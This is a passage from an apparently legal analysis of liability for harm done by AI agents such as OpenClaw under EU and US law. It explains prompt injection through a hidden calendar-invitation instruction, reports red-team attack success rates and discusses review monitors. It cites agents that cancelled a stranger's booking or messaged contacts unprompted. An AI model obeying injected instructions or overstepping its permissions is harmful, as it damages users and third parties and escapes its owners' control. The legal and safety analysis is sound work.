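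The company would have a credible defence, because an agent that stops for approval before every command is of little use and the documentation discloses the setting. Approval prompts may also protect people less than they seem to, since Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command. A guest who argues only that prompts should have been on will have trouble proving that they would have prevented the accident.

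A better argument would be for an automatic check. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* describes an optional "auto" mode in which commands on an approved list run at once and a second AI model reviews the others. The reviewer can approve low-risk commands, and doubtful ones go to the user. The same post calls running commands without approval prompts "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use", but leaves the default unchanged to preserve operator choice. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends auto mode for coding agents that need useful access to the computer.

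Anthropic made a similar mode, called auto mode, the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026, which suggests such a design is commercially workable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those using manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different work.

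Article 7(3) prevents a court from calling a product defective solely because a better one exists. The guest can still use the better design as evidence of what people may reasonably expect. In American federal courts, claimants generally can't prove a defect by pointing to safety measures taken after the accident. That rule wouldn't exclude auto mode, which was available before this winter.

The maker's description of its defaults may also affect its responsibility. OpenClaw's *Security* states that the program "ships with conservative defaults" and that users who keep them are "in good shape". The examples on that page concern who can reach the agent, such as the pairing code that strangers usually receive when they first message it. They do not concern what the agent may do to the computer. An ordinary reader could easily miss the difference and think the defaults cover both, and a court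 could hold a company to that broader impression.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). From then, the guest will also be able to cite the requirement that manufacturers supply products with a "secure by default configuration", quoted here from the text in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). Manufacturers can agree to a different configuration only with business customers. Because the requirement concerns cybersecurity, it applies more directly to an agent that a stranger can hijack than to one that misjudges the weather.

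An agent sold to the general public with unrestricted access to the computer and no check on its commands is probably defective, now that a workable check exists. The argument is weaker for a tool sold to programmers who know how to isolate it. In either case, the guest must show that the check would have stopped this action, and an automatic reviewer might have approved "turn off the heating" as low-risk.

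### Whether weakness to prompt injection is a defect

Prompt injection is an attack in which a stranger plants instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. For example, a calendar invitation could contain a hidden order to turn off the heating. Under Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. If it does, the attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the guest.

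The main argument against calling an agent's vulnerability to prompt injection a defect is that nobody has eliminated it, and people can't reasonably expect safety that no product offers. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that attackers who adapt to published defences have succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Products differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with an automatic reviewer and 19.03% of the time with full access. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the newer ones, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Still, the results weaken any claim that a high failure rate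 is unavoidable.

A manufacturer can't rely on the defence for undiscoverable defects in the case of prompt injection either. Article 11 excuses a manufacturer if scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Prompt injection is well known in the industry, and the defence does not cover defects that can be discovered but not fully fixed.

An open-source project's security policy does not determine whether its software is defective. OpenClaw's maintainers treat a report as out of scope if it relies on prompt injection alone and bypasses no security boundary. That is a sensible way to sort reports, since the underlying weakness lies in the model, but a court has to ask what the public may expect of the software.

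An agent is therefore unlikely to be defective just because prompt injection occasionally works on it. A stronger claim would be that the agent can do too much once hijacked. If one hidden sentence in an email can make an agent run any command on the computer, the maker has combined a known weakness with unlimited access. OpenClaw's documentation advises users to keep firm restrictions on tools and commands even with a strong model, and a company that sold the software could have applied some of those restrictions itself.

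### Whether configuration makes the user responsible

On the simplest view, configuration is ordinary use, because nobody can run a framework like OpenClaw without choosing a model, connecting accounts and setting permissions. Under Recital 46, foreseeable use includes the "ordinary use as determined by the design and construction of the product", so a maker that offers a setting must expect people to use it. A user can still be negligent in configuring the agent, but that doesn't make the product any less defective.

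The company would prefer to call the user's choices a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the law treats whoever made it as a new manufacturer. Courts look first to product-safety laws to decide whether a change meets that threshold, as they do for updates. Recital 39 mentions the General Product Safety Regulation (current text in European Union, 2026). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) sets out the definitions in the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

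| Law | When a change is substantial | A consumer's changes for their own use |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | It affects safety, the original risk assessment did not foresee it, and it creates, alters or increases a hazard | Never substantial |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose | No exception in the definition |
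| AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider's initial assessment did not foresee it, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | No exception in the definition |
| Product Liability Directive, where no other threshold exists | The maker's risk assessment did not foresee the change in performance, purpose or type, and the hazard changes or increases | No exception in the definition |

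The exception in the first row also covers changes made on a consumer's behalf, so paying somebody to set up the agent would not turn the customer into a manufacturer. The General Product Safety Regulation may not apply to software sold without a device. If it doesn't, the private user has a second protection under Article 8(2) of the directive. Someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if they then make it available on the market or put it into service, and the directive defines both as taking place in the course of a commercial activity.

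All these definitions assume that a modification happens at a particular moment, but an agent may store new memories or install tools every day. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework". The mismatch should matter less for liability when the agent changes itself, because its maker designed it to do so.

The company could also argue that the user combined a framework, a model and skills into a new product and is therefore its manufacturer. Article 4(10)(c), under which a hotel that builds an agent for its own use can count as a manufacturer, has no exception for private individuals. But choosing from menus may not count as producing anything, just as plugging a lamp into a timer doesn't make someone a lamp manufacturer. A user who writes their own program to connect the parts is closer to being a manufacturer.

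A private person who meets the directive's definition of a manufacturer can still owe nothing under it, because Article 11 exempts manufacturers who prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The exemption may no longer apply if the user regularly rents a room to paying guests and has the agent run the room's heating.

That would not release the framework company from liability. According to recital 36, an injured person can claim from the maker of a component even if someone else integrated it outside the main manufacturer's control, as long as the component is itself a product. The company would then share liability with the user, unless it could show that its software was not defective.

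### How far the user can go

A maker can foresee that users will switch off approval prompts, especially if it provides the switch. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a type of command. A European court would therefore ask whether the product stayed reasonably safe without prompts, for instance by blocking a few catastrophic actions.

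New York's courts have considered similar arguments about machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for a worker's hand injury. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift whose manufacturer had made the safety guard removable. A built-in switch for approvals resembles the removable guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder missing its guard, the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn of the danger of removing a safety device even when it isn't liable for the design.

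Adding a skill is also ordinary use, but the framework company isn't automatically liable for a stranger's mistakes, even if it recommended certain brands of skill. By contrast, in Recital 50's example, a company that presents a smart television as including a video app remains liable for defects in the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company's website. A framework sold as "able to run your heating" through a named skill resembles that television, but the comparison doesn't extend to an obscure skill that the user found on a forum. The framework may still be defective itself if it gives every skill access to the whole computer.

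Users can change the agent's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, without altering the program. OpenClaw's setup process prompts users to choose a personality, and a maker can predict that some will write "do whatever it takes and never bother me". A reasonably safe product should withstand such an instruction. An order to break into a neighbour's thermostat falls outside foreseeable use, which covers only lawful behaviour.

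The company has its best chance of escaping liability when the user has edited the code. If the user deletes the lines that enforce a minimum temperature, the defect arises after the sale and the company did not introduce it. The guest could answer that the manufacturer's control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and that an open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the code. Taken literally, this would make a company that sells open-source software liable for every stranger's changes, so courts will probably require that the company approved the particular change. An edit also does not excuse the company from liability for an unrelated defect. Chris Boyd rewrote parts of OpenClaw to make it safer, and a user who does this should not lose a claim about a defect in code they did not change.

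Users can easily replace a framework's model with a downloadable one stripped of its safety training, and makers know that people do this. The public can hardly expect a framework to remain as safe with a model altered to stop refusing requests. A user who connected such a model to anything dangerous would probably be negligent. Much would still depend on the cause of the accident. If the framework itself misread the temperature, an unaltered model might have made the same mistake, and the company would remain liable.

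### The heating case

Suppose the company advertises its framework for smart homes, so using it to control heating is plainly foreseeable. The guest's chances of success depend on why the agent turned the heating off.

A vague instruction such as "keep the bills down" gives the guest a strong claim. People can be expected to talk to an agent that way, and the public is entitled to expect that a heating controller won't treat it as permission to freeze an occupied house. If the cause was a default that let the agent act without asking the user for approval, the guest must show, as in a negligence claim, that asking would have helped. Even if the user was asleep, it would have helped if the company's framework refuses a command by default when nobody answers in time, as OpenClaw does.

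A model's error is harder to attribute to the company if the user chose the model. But every model makes mistakes, and a framework that lets a single mistake cut off the heating on a freezing night may be defective whichever model it runs. If the fault was in the volunteer's skill, the guest would have to show that the company had presented the skill as part of its product, or that the framework should have contained the damage.

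Many thermostats turn the heating on automatically near freezing point to protect against frost. If any connected program can disable this protection, the thermostat itself could also be defective, although its maker isn't liable for the agent's faults.

If the framework was defective, the user's carelessness doesn't reduce what the company owes the guest, but it could reduce or defeat the user's own claim for the family photographs. Under Article 13, compensation can be reduced because of the injured person's fault but not because of a third party's.

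## Provider and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives the guest with the broken hip no claim for damages. It is safety regulation that sets duties for people who supply or use AI, and public authorities enforce those duties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to an authority, which may investigate and impose a fine, but none of the fine goes to the person harmed. Compensation still depends on the law of negligence and defective products.

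The duties depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act bans some practices outright, such as harmful manipulation. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants. It requires some other systems, including chatbots, to be open about being AI. Most remaining uses carry few duties. The maximum fines, as *EU AI Act penalties enforcement* lists them, fall into three bands:

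| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For large companies the higher figure is the limit, and for small and medium-sized ones the lower.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, generally gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of a system when the same corporate group supplies both the system and its model. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise an agent that OpenAI sells with its own model, while a national authority would supervise OpenClaw running on Claude.

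### Roles in the OpenClaw chain

Under Article 3, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity.

It is debatable whether OpenClaw by itself is an AI system. The definition requires a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and in OpenClaw the model does that work. On a narrow reading, the maintainers supply a tool, and the AI system comes into existence only when the user connects a model. On a broader reading, OpenClaw is already an AI system because its maintainers designed it to run with a model and it does little without one. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed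 within the AI Act?* states only that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system. The roles are probably these:

| Person | Likely role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Company behind the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| OpenClaw foundation | Provider of an AI system, or only a supplier of tools |
| Volunteer who writes a skill | Supplier of a tool or component |
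| Company selling a finished agent built on OpenClaw | Provider of an AI system |
| Business whose staff use an agent | Deployer |
| Private user | Usually none |

### Private users and users at work

Article 2(10) exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations of deployers. The user in the heating case therefore has no deployer duties, and Andrew would have had none if his gym had been in the EU.

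The definition of a provider has no exception for personal, non-professional use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a regulator could argue that someone who assembles an agent at home has developed a system and put it into service. That person would reply that they didn't do so under their own name or trademark. The dispute rarely matters, because home projects seldom fall into the categories that carry serious duties.

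Whether someone is a deployer under the AI Act depends mainly on whether their activity is professional, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat an activity as professional if it regularly brings in money. The GDPR's household exception is different, because a public post can fall outside it even if its author earns nothing. A hobby blogger whose agent publishes a post about a named person could therefore have to comply with the GDPR without being a deployer.

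Using an agent for work makes the user, or the user's employer, a deployer, but that status by itself brings few duties. The deployer must not use AI for a prohibited practice, must disclose certain AI-generated content, and must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the Omnibus, it had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of understanding. A lawyer whose agent files client emails has few other duties under the Act, though professional rules may impose others.

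Much more applies if the system is high-risk. Under Article 26, the deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and report the problem if it appears dangerous;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them, if the use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses.

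### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception "surprisingly limited".

The transparency limit is the one most likely to affect OpenClaw. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the Commission's guidance on this duty gives agents as an example. When Chris Boyd's agent texted random contacts from his iMessage account, they had good reason to think he had written the messages. If this happened in the EU today, the foundation could argue that it designed OpenClaw to interact with its user, who knows it is software. That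 argument is weak because people install OpenClaw partly so that it can write to others.

The Product Liability Directive's exemption for software depends on whether the software is supplied as part of a commercial activity. The AI Act's exemption depends first on the licence, then on how the software makes money and what it is for. Under Recital 103, AI components do not qualify for the open-source exemption if their supplier sells or otherwise monetises them, for instance through paid support or by using personal data (with the same narrow exception as in the directive). Publishing code in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

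The two laws can therefore treat the same project differently. Recital 103 of the AI Act makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. A three-person firm that sells support for its free agent to a five-person bakery can therefore keep the AI Act's exemption, although the support probably makes its activity commercial under the directive. A charity that gives away a high-risk system may be covered by the AI Act but not the directive, because only the directive requires a commercial activity for "putting into service". Both laws require one for "placing on the market".

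The provider of a high-risk system must normally have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical help they will give. Under Recital 89, this requirement does not apply to suppliers who publish tools or components under an open-source licence, though the recital encourages them to document their work. The volunteer who wrote the heating skill would therefore not need such an agreement with a company that built it into a high-risk product.

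This relief does not cover general-purpose models. According to Recital 104, the provider of an open model is exempt from some transparency duties if it publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

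### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

A user or business can take on a provider's duties without building anything from scratch. Article 25 treats someone as the provider of a high-risk system if they:

- put their name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already in use or on the market;
- substantially modify such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

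The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. The Omnibus made refusal punishable by fines in the middle band (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The first provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In either case it remains subject to product liability, so it may still have to pay for a defect in its software.

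These rules are hard to apply to agents because the key terms are vague. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says that definitions such as "substantial modification" create "as many questions as" they answer. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) emphasises that AI systems change frequently. An OpenClaw agent can change whenever its user adds a skill or switches models.

### A landlord screens tenants

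Suppose a landlord with a dozen flats installs OpenClaw, connects an online model, and gives the agent access to the applications for a vacant flat. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, scores each applicant's ability to pay the rent, and sends the landlord a shortlist of five. Letting a dozen flats is a business, so the private-use exclusion does not apply.

Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, has no entry for private tenancies, but it includes systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a credit agency whose scores other businesses use when deciding on access to housing. The landlord's agent uses the same kind of information as credit scoring to predict the same thing, whether someone will pay, so a regulator would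 probably treat it as high-risk even if the landlord objected that a tenant isn't borrowing money.

An agent that only arranged viewings would not be high-risk. One that ranked applicants by how quiet they seemed would probably not be high-risk either, because quietness has nothing to do with creditworthiness, although data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. According to AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, a system on the list that profiles individuals can never use this exemption, and automatically scoring someone's finances is profiling, so the landlord could not rely on it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on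 the list, so making the final choice personally would not help the landlord either. The draft guidelines also treat linked components with a joint high-risk purpose as one system, so the landlord could not avoid the high-risk classification by having one skill read the payslips and another calculate the scores.

The provider's identity is less clear. If OpenClaw's documentation consistently ruled out high-risk uses, the landlord would have changed OpenClaw's purpose and become the provider. But under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. On that reading, the foundation could be the provider of a high-risk system and lose the open-source exemption, and the landlord would then have only a deployer's duties.

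That outcome would be harsh on a free project that has never mentioned tenants. It would also give maintainers a strong reason to add exclusions to their documentation, which may be what the Commission wants. An exclusion stated only in the terms of service would not be enough if the project's examples promoted the excluded use. The draft is not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

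The landlord could also argue that typing an instruction uses the system without changing its intended purpose, since Article 3 defines that purpose as the use the provider intends. The better reading is that the instruction does change the purpose, because somebody has to assess a system before it scores people, and only the landlord knows that it will. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the matter.

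As provider, the landlord would have to prepare technical documentation, run a quality management system, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. Smaller businesses may use a simplified quality management system. A landlord could hardly do all this for a program written by strangers, and could probably demand help only from the company behind the model. It would be more sensible not to use the agent for the scoring.

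The lower limit on fines applies to small businesses. If the landlord's only turnover is €200,000 a year in rent, the maximum fine is therefore 3% of that, or €6,000.

### When the duties begin

The landlord has another year before the high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What begins to apply |
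|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties and the main enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
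| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |

If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the Act's duties for such systems begin, those duties generally do not apply until its design changes significantly. This exemption may not protect OpenClaw users for long because the program changes often.

### Whether the Act fits agents

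The Commission holds that agents need no separate category because the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are "sufficient to cover" them. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

Researchers differ on how well this works. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. That division suits a chain in which each company does one job, but an OpenClaw user may be both integrator and deployer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the deeper problem is applying rules about distinct modifications to software that keeps changing.

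Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief about liability, proposes sorting agents into five levels by how independently they act. At the lowest two, where the user supervises closely, the user would bear most of the liability. Responsibility would shift towards developers at the next two and rest largely with them at the top. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving vehicles, which shields the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself.

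The four test cases show a weakness in classifying agents by purpose. Each agent could do serious damage, but none appears to be a high-risk system. Annex III covers heating only as critical infrastructure, and the Omnibus doesn't count functions that serve only convenience or efficiency as safety functions, so an agent that lowers one household's heating bill probably isn't covered. A much less capable program that only calculates credit scores would be classified as high-risk.

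Interface's approach has its own difficulty with user-configured agents. A car's manufacturer decides how autonomous the car is, but OpenClaw's users can increase their agent's autonomy by switching off approvals. If liability moved to developers as autonomy rose, users could reduce their responsibility by supervising less. The brief partly addresses this by calling for explicit standards of care for how users configure agents. A workable rule would have to distinguish autonomy the developer built in from autonomy the user chose.

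### Breaches of the Act in civil claims

The Act creates no claim for damages, but a breach of it can support a claim under other law. Interface notes that courts also look at applicable legal requirements when deciding what reasonable care requires. From December 2027, a business that let an untrained employee oversee a high-risk agent would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. In a product liability claim, breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

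A breach could matter even more to someone who has lost only money. Suppose the landlord's agent misreads a payslip and rejects a nurse, who then has to rent a more expensive flat. The main fault provision of the German Civil Code does not cover that purely financial loss, but section 823(2), which makes a person liable for breaking a law intended to protect others, can. The nurse would have to persuade the court that the AI Act duty that was breached is meant to protect individuals from that kind of loss. No leading ruling has settled that question yet.

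The nurse would also have to prove that the breach caused the loss. If the landlord merely forgot to register the system, the agent would have misread the payslip anyway. The link between breach and loss is much stronger if nobody competent was checking the agent's work. A private user with no duties under the Act can still be negligent.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care and the AI's output if the claimant proved that the breach had occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the harm. The defendant could then have tried to disprove the link.

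The proposal applied that presumption to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to determine its operating conditions when required and able to do so. Judges would have had to decide whether setting an agent's permissions fitted either description.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. Officially, it withdrew the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the member states. Industry groups had argued that the new Product Liability Directive made a second law unnecessary, and the Commission was by then trying to simplify its digital rules. Axel Voss, the German conservative responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty. With the proposal withdrawn, the nurse must rely on national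 rules of evidence to find out how the agent reached its score, because the landlord holds the logs.

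## The company that supplies the model

For the guest with the broken hip, the company behind the model is an attractive defendant. It sells access, so the open-source exclusion doesn't protect it, and it can probably afford the damages. But it didn't assemble the agent, and it knew nothing about the boiler, the skill or the frost. According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), American courts have few precedents for deciding who pays in such a case, and both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

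### Product, component or connected service

Under the Product Liability Directive, the guest could describe an online model as a product, as a component of the agent, or as a service connected to it.

The guest's best argument is that the model is a product, since the directive covers online software. The provider might object that recital 13 mentions AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it. That objection looks weak, because the directive's own term is "software" and AI systems are only an example. The provider could also argue that a model is mere information rather than a product, like the content of an e-book, because it consists largely of numbers produced by training. But people run a model to get work done, not to read its content.

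A component is any item integrated into a product or connected to it. The maker of a defective component is strictly liable if the component makes the whole product defective and was integrated or connected under the control of the product's manufacturer. If a company sells a heating controller with Claude already connected, and the model is the defective part, the guest can claim from both that company and Anthropic. Anthropic would escape component liability if it proved that the danger came from the controller's design.

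A related service is a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives as examples a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature and a voice assistant that controls other devices. An online model fits this definition well, since OpenClaw can do very little without one. But the directive treats related services as a kind of component, so the same condition about the manufacturer's control applies.

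That condition is a problem for the guest because the user chose the model and entered the key. OpenClaw's maintainers only made the connection technically possible, which doesn't count as consent. The guest's component and related-service arguments would therefore probably fail, and the guest would have to show that the model is a product in its own right, in which case it doesn't matter who connected it.

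### What would make a model defective

Every model makes mistakes, and the provider of a general-purpose model can't know which of the model's outputs will control a boiler. One wrong answer probably isn't enough to show that the model is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The guest would have a better case if the model regularly turned the heating off after being told that the house was occupied and close to freezing.

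In the gym case, the model itself looks more like the cause. Neither Andrew's settings nor the framework included an instruction to cancel a stranger's place. Steinberger's remark that the latest models usually reject such behaviour would support a claim that people may expect a refusal. The stranger still couldn't use the directive, because it doesn't provide compensation for a lost place in a queue.

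An online provider can also change the model after the user has tested it. Suppose the user in the heating case ran the agent safely for a month, and then in January the provider replaced the model with a version that misreads the skill's temperature reports. As with any update, the provider could not defend itself by showing that the earlier version worked.

Providers often point out in their defence that people know AI makes mistakes. A German court rejected a similar argument in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court was not persuaded that users could check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". But Google published those summaries on its own search page, whereas a provider whose model runs somebody else's agent could reply that the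 command to the boiler was part of the user's activities.

### Models that people download

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download and run it. When someone else runs the model, the company doesn't see the agent's requests and can't switch the model off.

The open-source exclusion would probably protect a university that publishes a model purely for research, but not a company that gives one away to attract customers to its paid services.

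A developer that can't monitor downloaded copies is still liable, on the same terms as an online provider, for defects present at release, such as a model confusing Celsius with Fahrenheit. Its liability is less certain for dangers that emerge later. A developer that regularly publishes corrected versions arguably keeps the ability to supply updates, and with it some control, but it can't install them on anyone's computer.

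Home users often run a compressed version of a model instead of the file the developer published, because the largest models don't fit on an ordinary computer. Volunteers make these versions, which need less memory but can be less accurate. The guest would argue that any developer can foresee compression. The developer would answer that the compression caused the error and that it had no part in the compression. An expert could test whether compression caused the error by giving both versions the same temperature report. The user normally still has the exact file the agent ran, whereas an online provider may have retired its model by the time of the trial.

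An injured person who wins a claim might still not get compensation if the developer is a Chinese company with no European office. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8 of the Product Liability Directive lets the injured person claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. But a person who downloads a model for use at home isn't an importer, because importing means placing a product on the EU market.

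A cloud company may also run a downloadable model for its customers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* asks who should pay if an agent built on such a model harms another company. Under the directive, a cloud company that offers the model under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, so the guest could claim compensation from it even if they can't claim from the original developer.

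### Strict liability under current American law

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence.

Product liability is one possible way around that burden. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that someone harmed by a product can bring a claim against anyone in its supply chain. The guest would first have to persuade a court that a model is a product. Even then, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a component supplier is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A provider that merely issued a key to an OpenClaw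 user did not substantially take part in the integration.

The other route is the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts apply it to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An older version of the test also considers the activity's value to the community, which is close to Calo's point. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category as blasting.

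Much depends on how a court describes the activity. Using AI agents is common (people start millions of OpenClaw agents every week), but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. The guest would therefore have to argue that training the model is the dangerous activity. That argument seems more plausible after an AI-assisted attack on a power grid than after one burst pipe.

### Careful testing, release and monitoring

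Calo expects negligence law to encourage stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Nobody has settled what care a model provider must take. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, lists relevant practices in detail in its template bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. A court need not follow the bill, but a claimant's lawyer might ask about the practices it lists.

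Before release, a careful provider would test what harm the model can do and have sufficiently independent people try to make it misbehave. It would test under realistic conditions, keep the results, and repeat the tests after important changes. OpenClaw is so widely used that a careful provider would probably test the model inside it, with access to tools and with vague instructions like "keep the bills down", even though it couldn't test the model with every boiler.

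The provider must then decide whether to release the model, and with what safeguards and warnings. If the provider saw the model cancel other people's bookings in tests and released it without a fix or a warning, a jury could easily find the provider careless. If reasonable tests showed no such behaviour, the provider would have a good defence even if the model later cancelled other people's bookings.

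After release, the provider should collect reports of harm, investigate them, and correct or withdraw the model if necessary. An online provider can also use automated filters to check the requests it receives for signs of danger. It can reasonably watch only so much, because those requests may contain a user's whole inbox. The provider also sees only what the agent sends, so it may not know whether an instruction is dangerous in context. For example, turning off the heating is harmless in July but can freeze the pipes in winter. Monitoring is therefore more likely to catch a break-in than a mistake of this kind.

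A developer that publishes weights can't monitor them and isn't careless for failing to. But it knows before release that it will lose control of them, which is a reason to take more care at that stage. The list in the model bill therefore includes testing whether further training can remove the safeguards. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that legislators consider strict liability for malicious use of published weights, since a company can't recall them.

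Proving what went wrong inside a model may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A court may infer fault from that without examining the underlying data. Turning off the heating in an occupied house during a frost looks like a similar mistake. But the comparison works less well for an agent its user assembled, because one company usually answers for the whole car, while the guest must first rule out the user's instruction, the framework and the volunteer's skill.

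### When someone else's act breaks the chain

A provider will often argue that the user's carelessness, or a stranger's crime, was the real cause of the harm. In American law, another person's act generally relieves a defendant of liability only if it was so unforeseeable or extraordinary that holding the defendant liable would be unfair. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, injuring a worker. New York's highest court held that the driver's negligence did not automatically excuse the contractor, because a car entering the site was the very danger a proper barrier should have guarded against.

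A user who gives an agent too much access is acting just as predictably. If the provider was careless in training a model that turns off heating in freezing houses, the user's failure to set a minimum temperature probably doesn't break the chain of causation. A user who deliberately orders the agent to turn off the heat to drive out a guest is more likely to break it.

Two American rulings on terrorism illustrate the range of outcomes when a stranger commits a crime:

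- In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeal court held that the maker of the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing was not liable. The bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation.
- In the *September 11 Litigation* (2003), a federal judge let claims proceed against Boeing over the design of its cockpit doors. Hijackers entering the cockpit were among the dangers that a secure door should prevent.

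A provider that carelessly leaves its model open to prompt injection looks more like Boeing, because hidden instructions are a known danger and companies train models to resist them. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to write an ordinary fraudulent letter looks more like the bomber buying fertiliser. The hardest case is the criminal who first removes the model's safety training. The developer could foresee this, but courts are much more reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for a deliberate crime than for a customer's carelessness.

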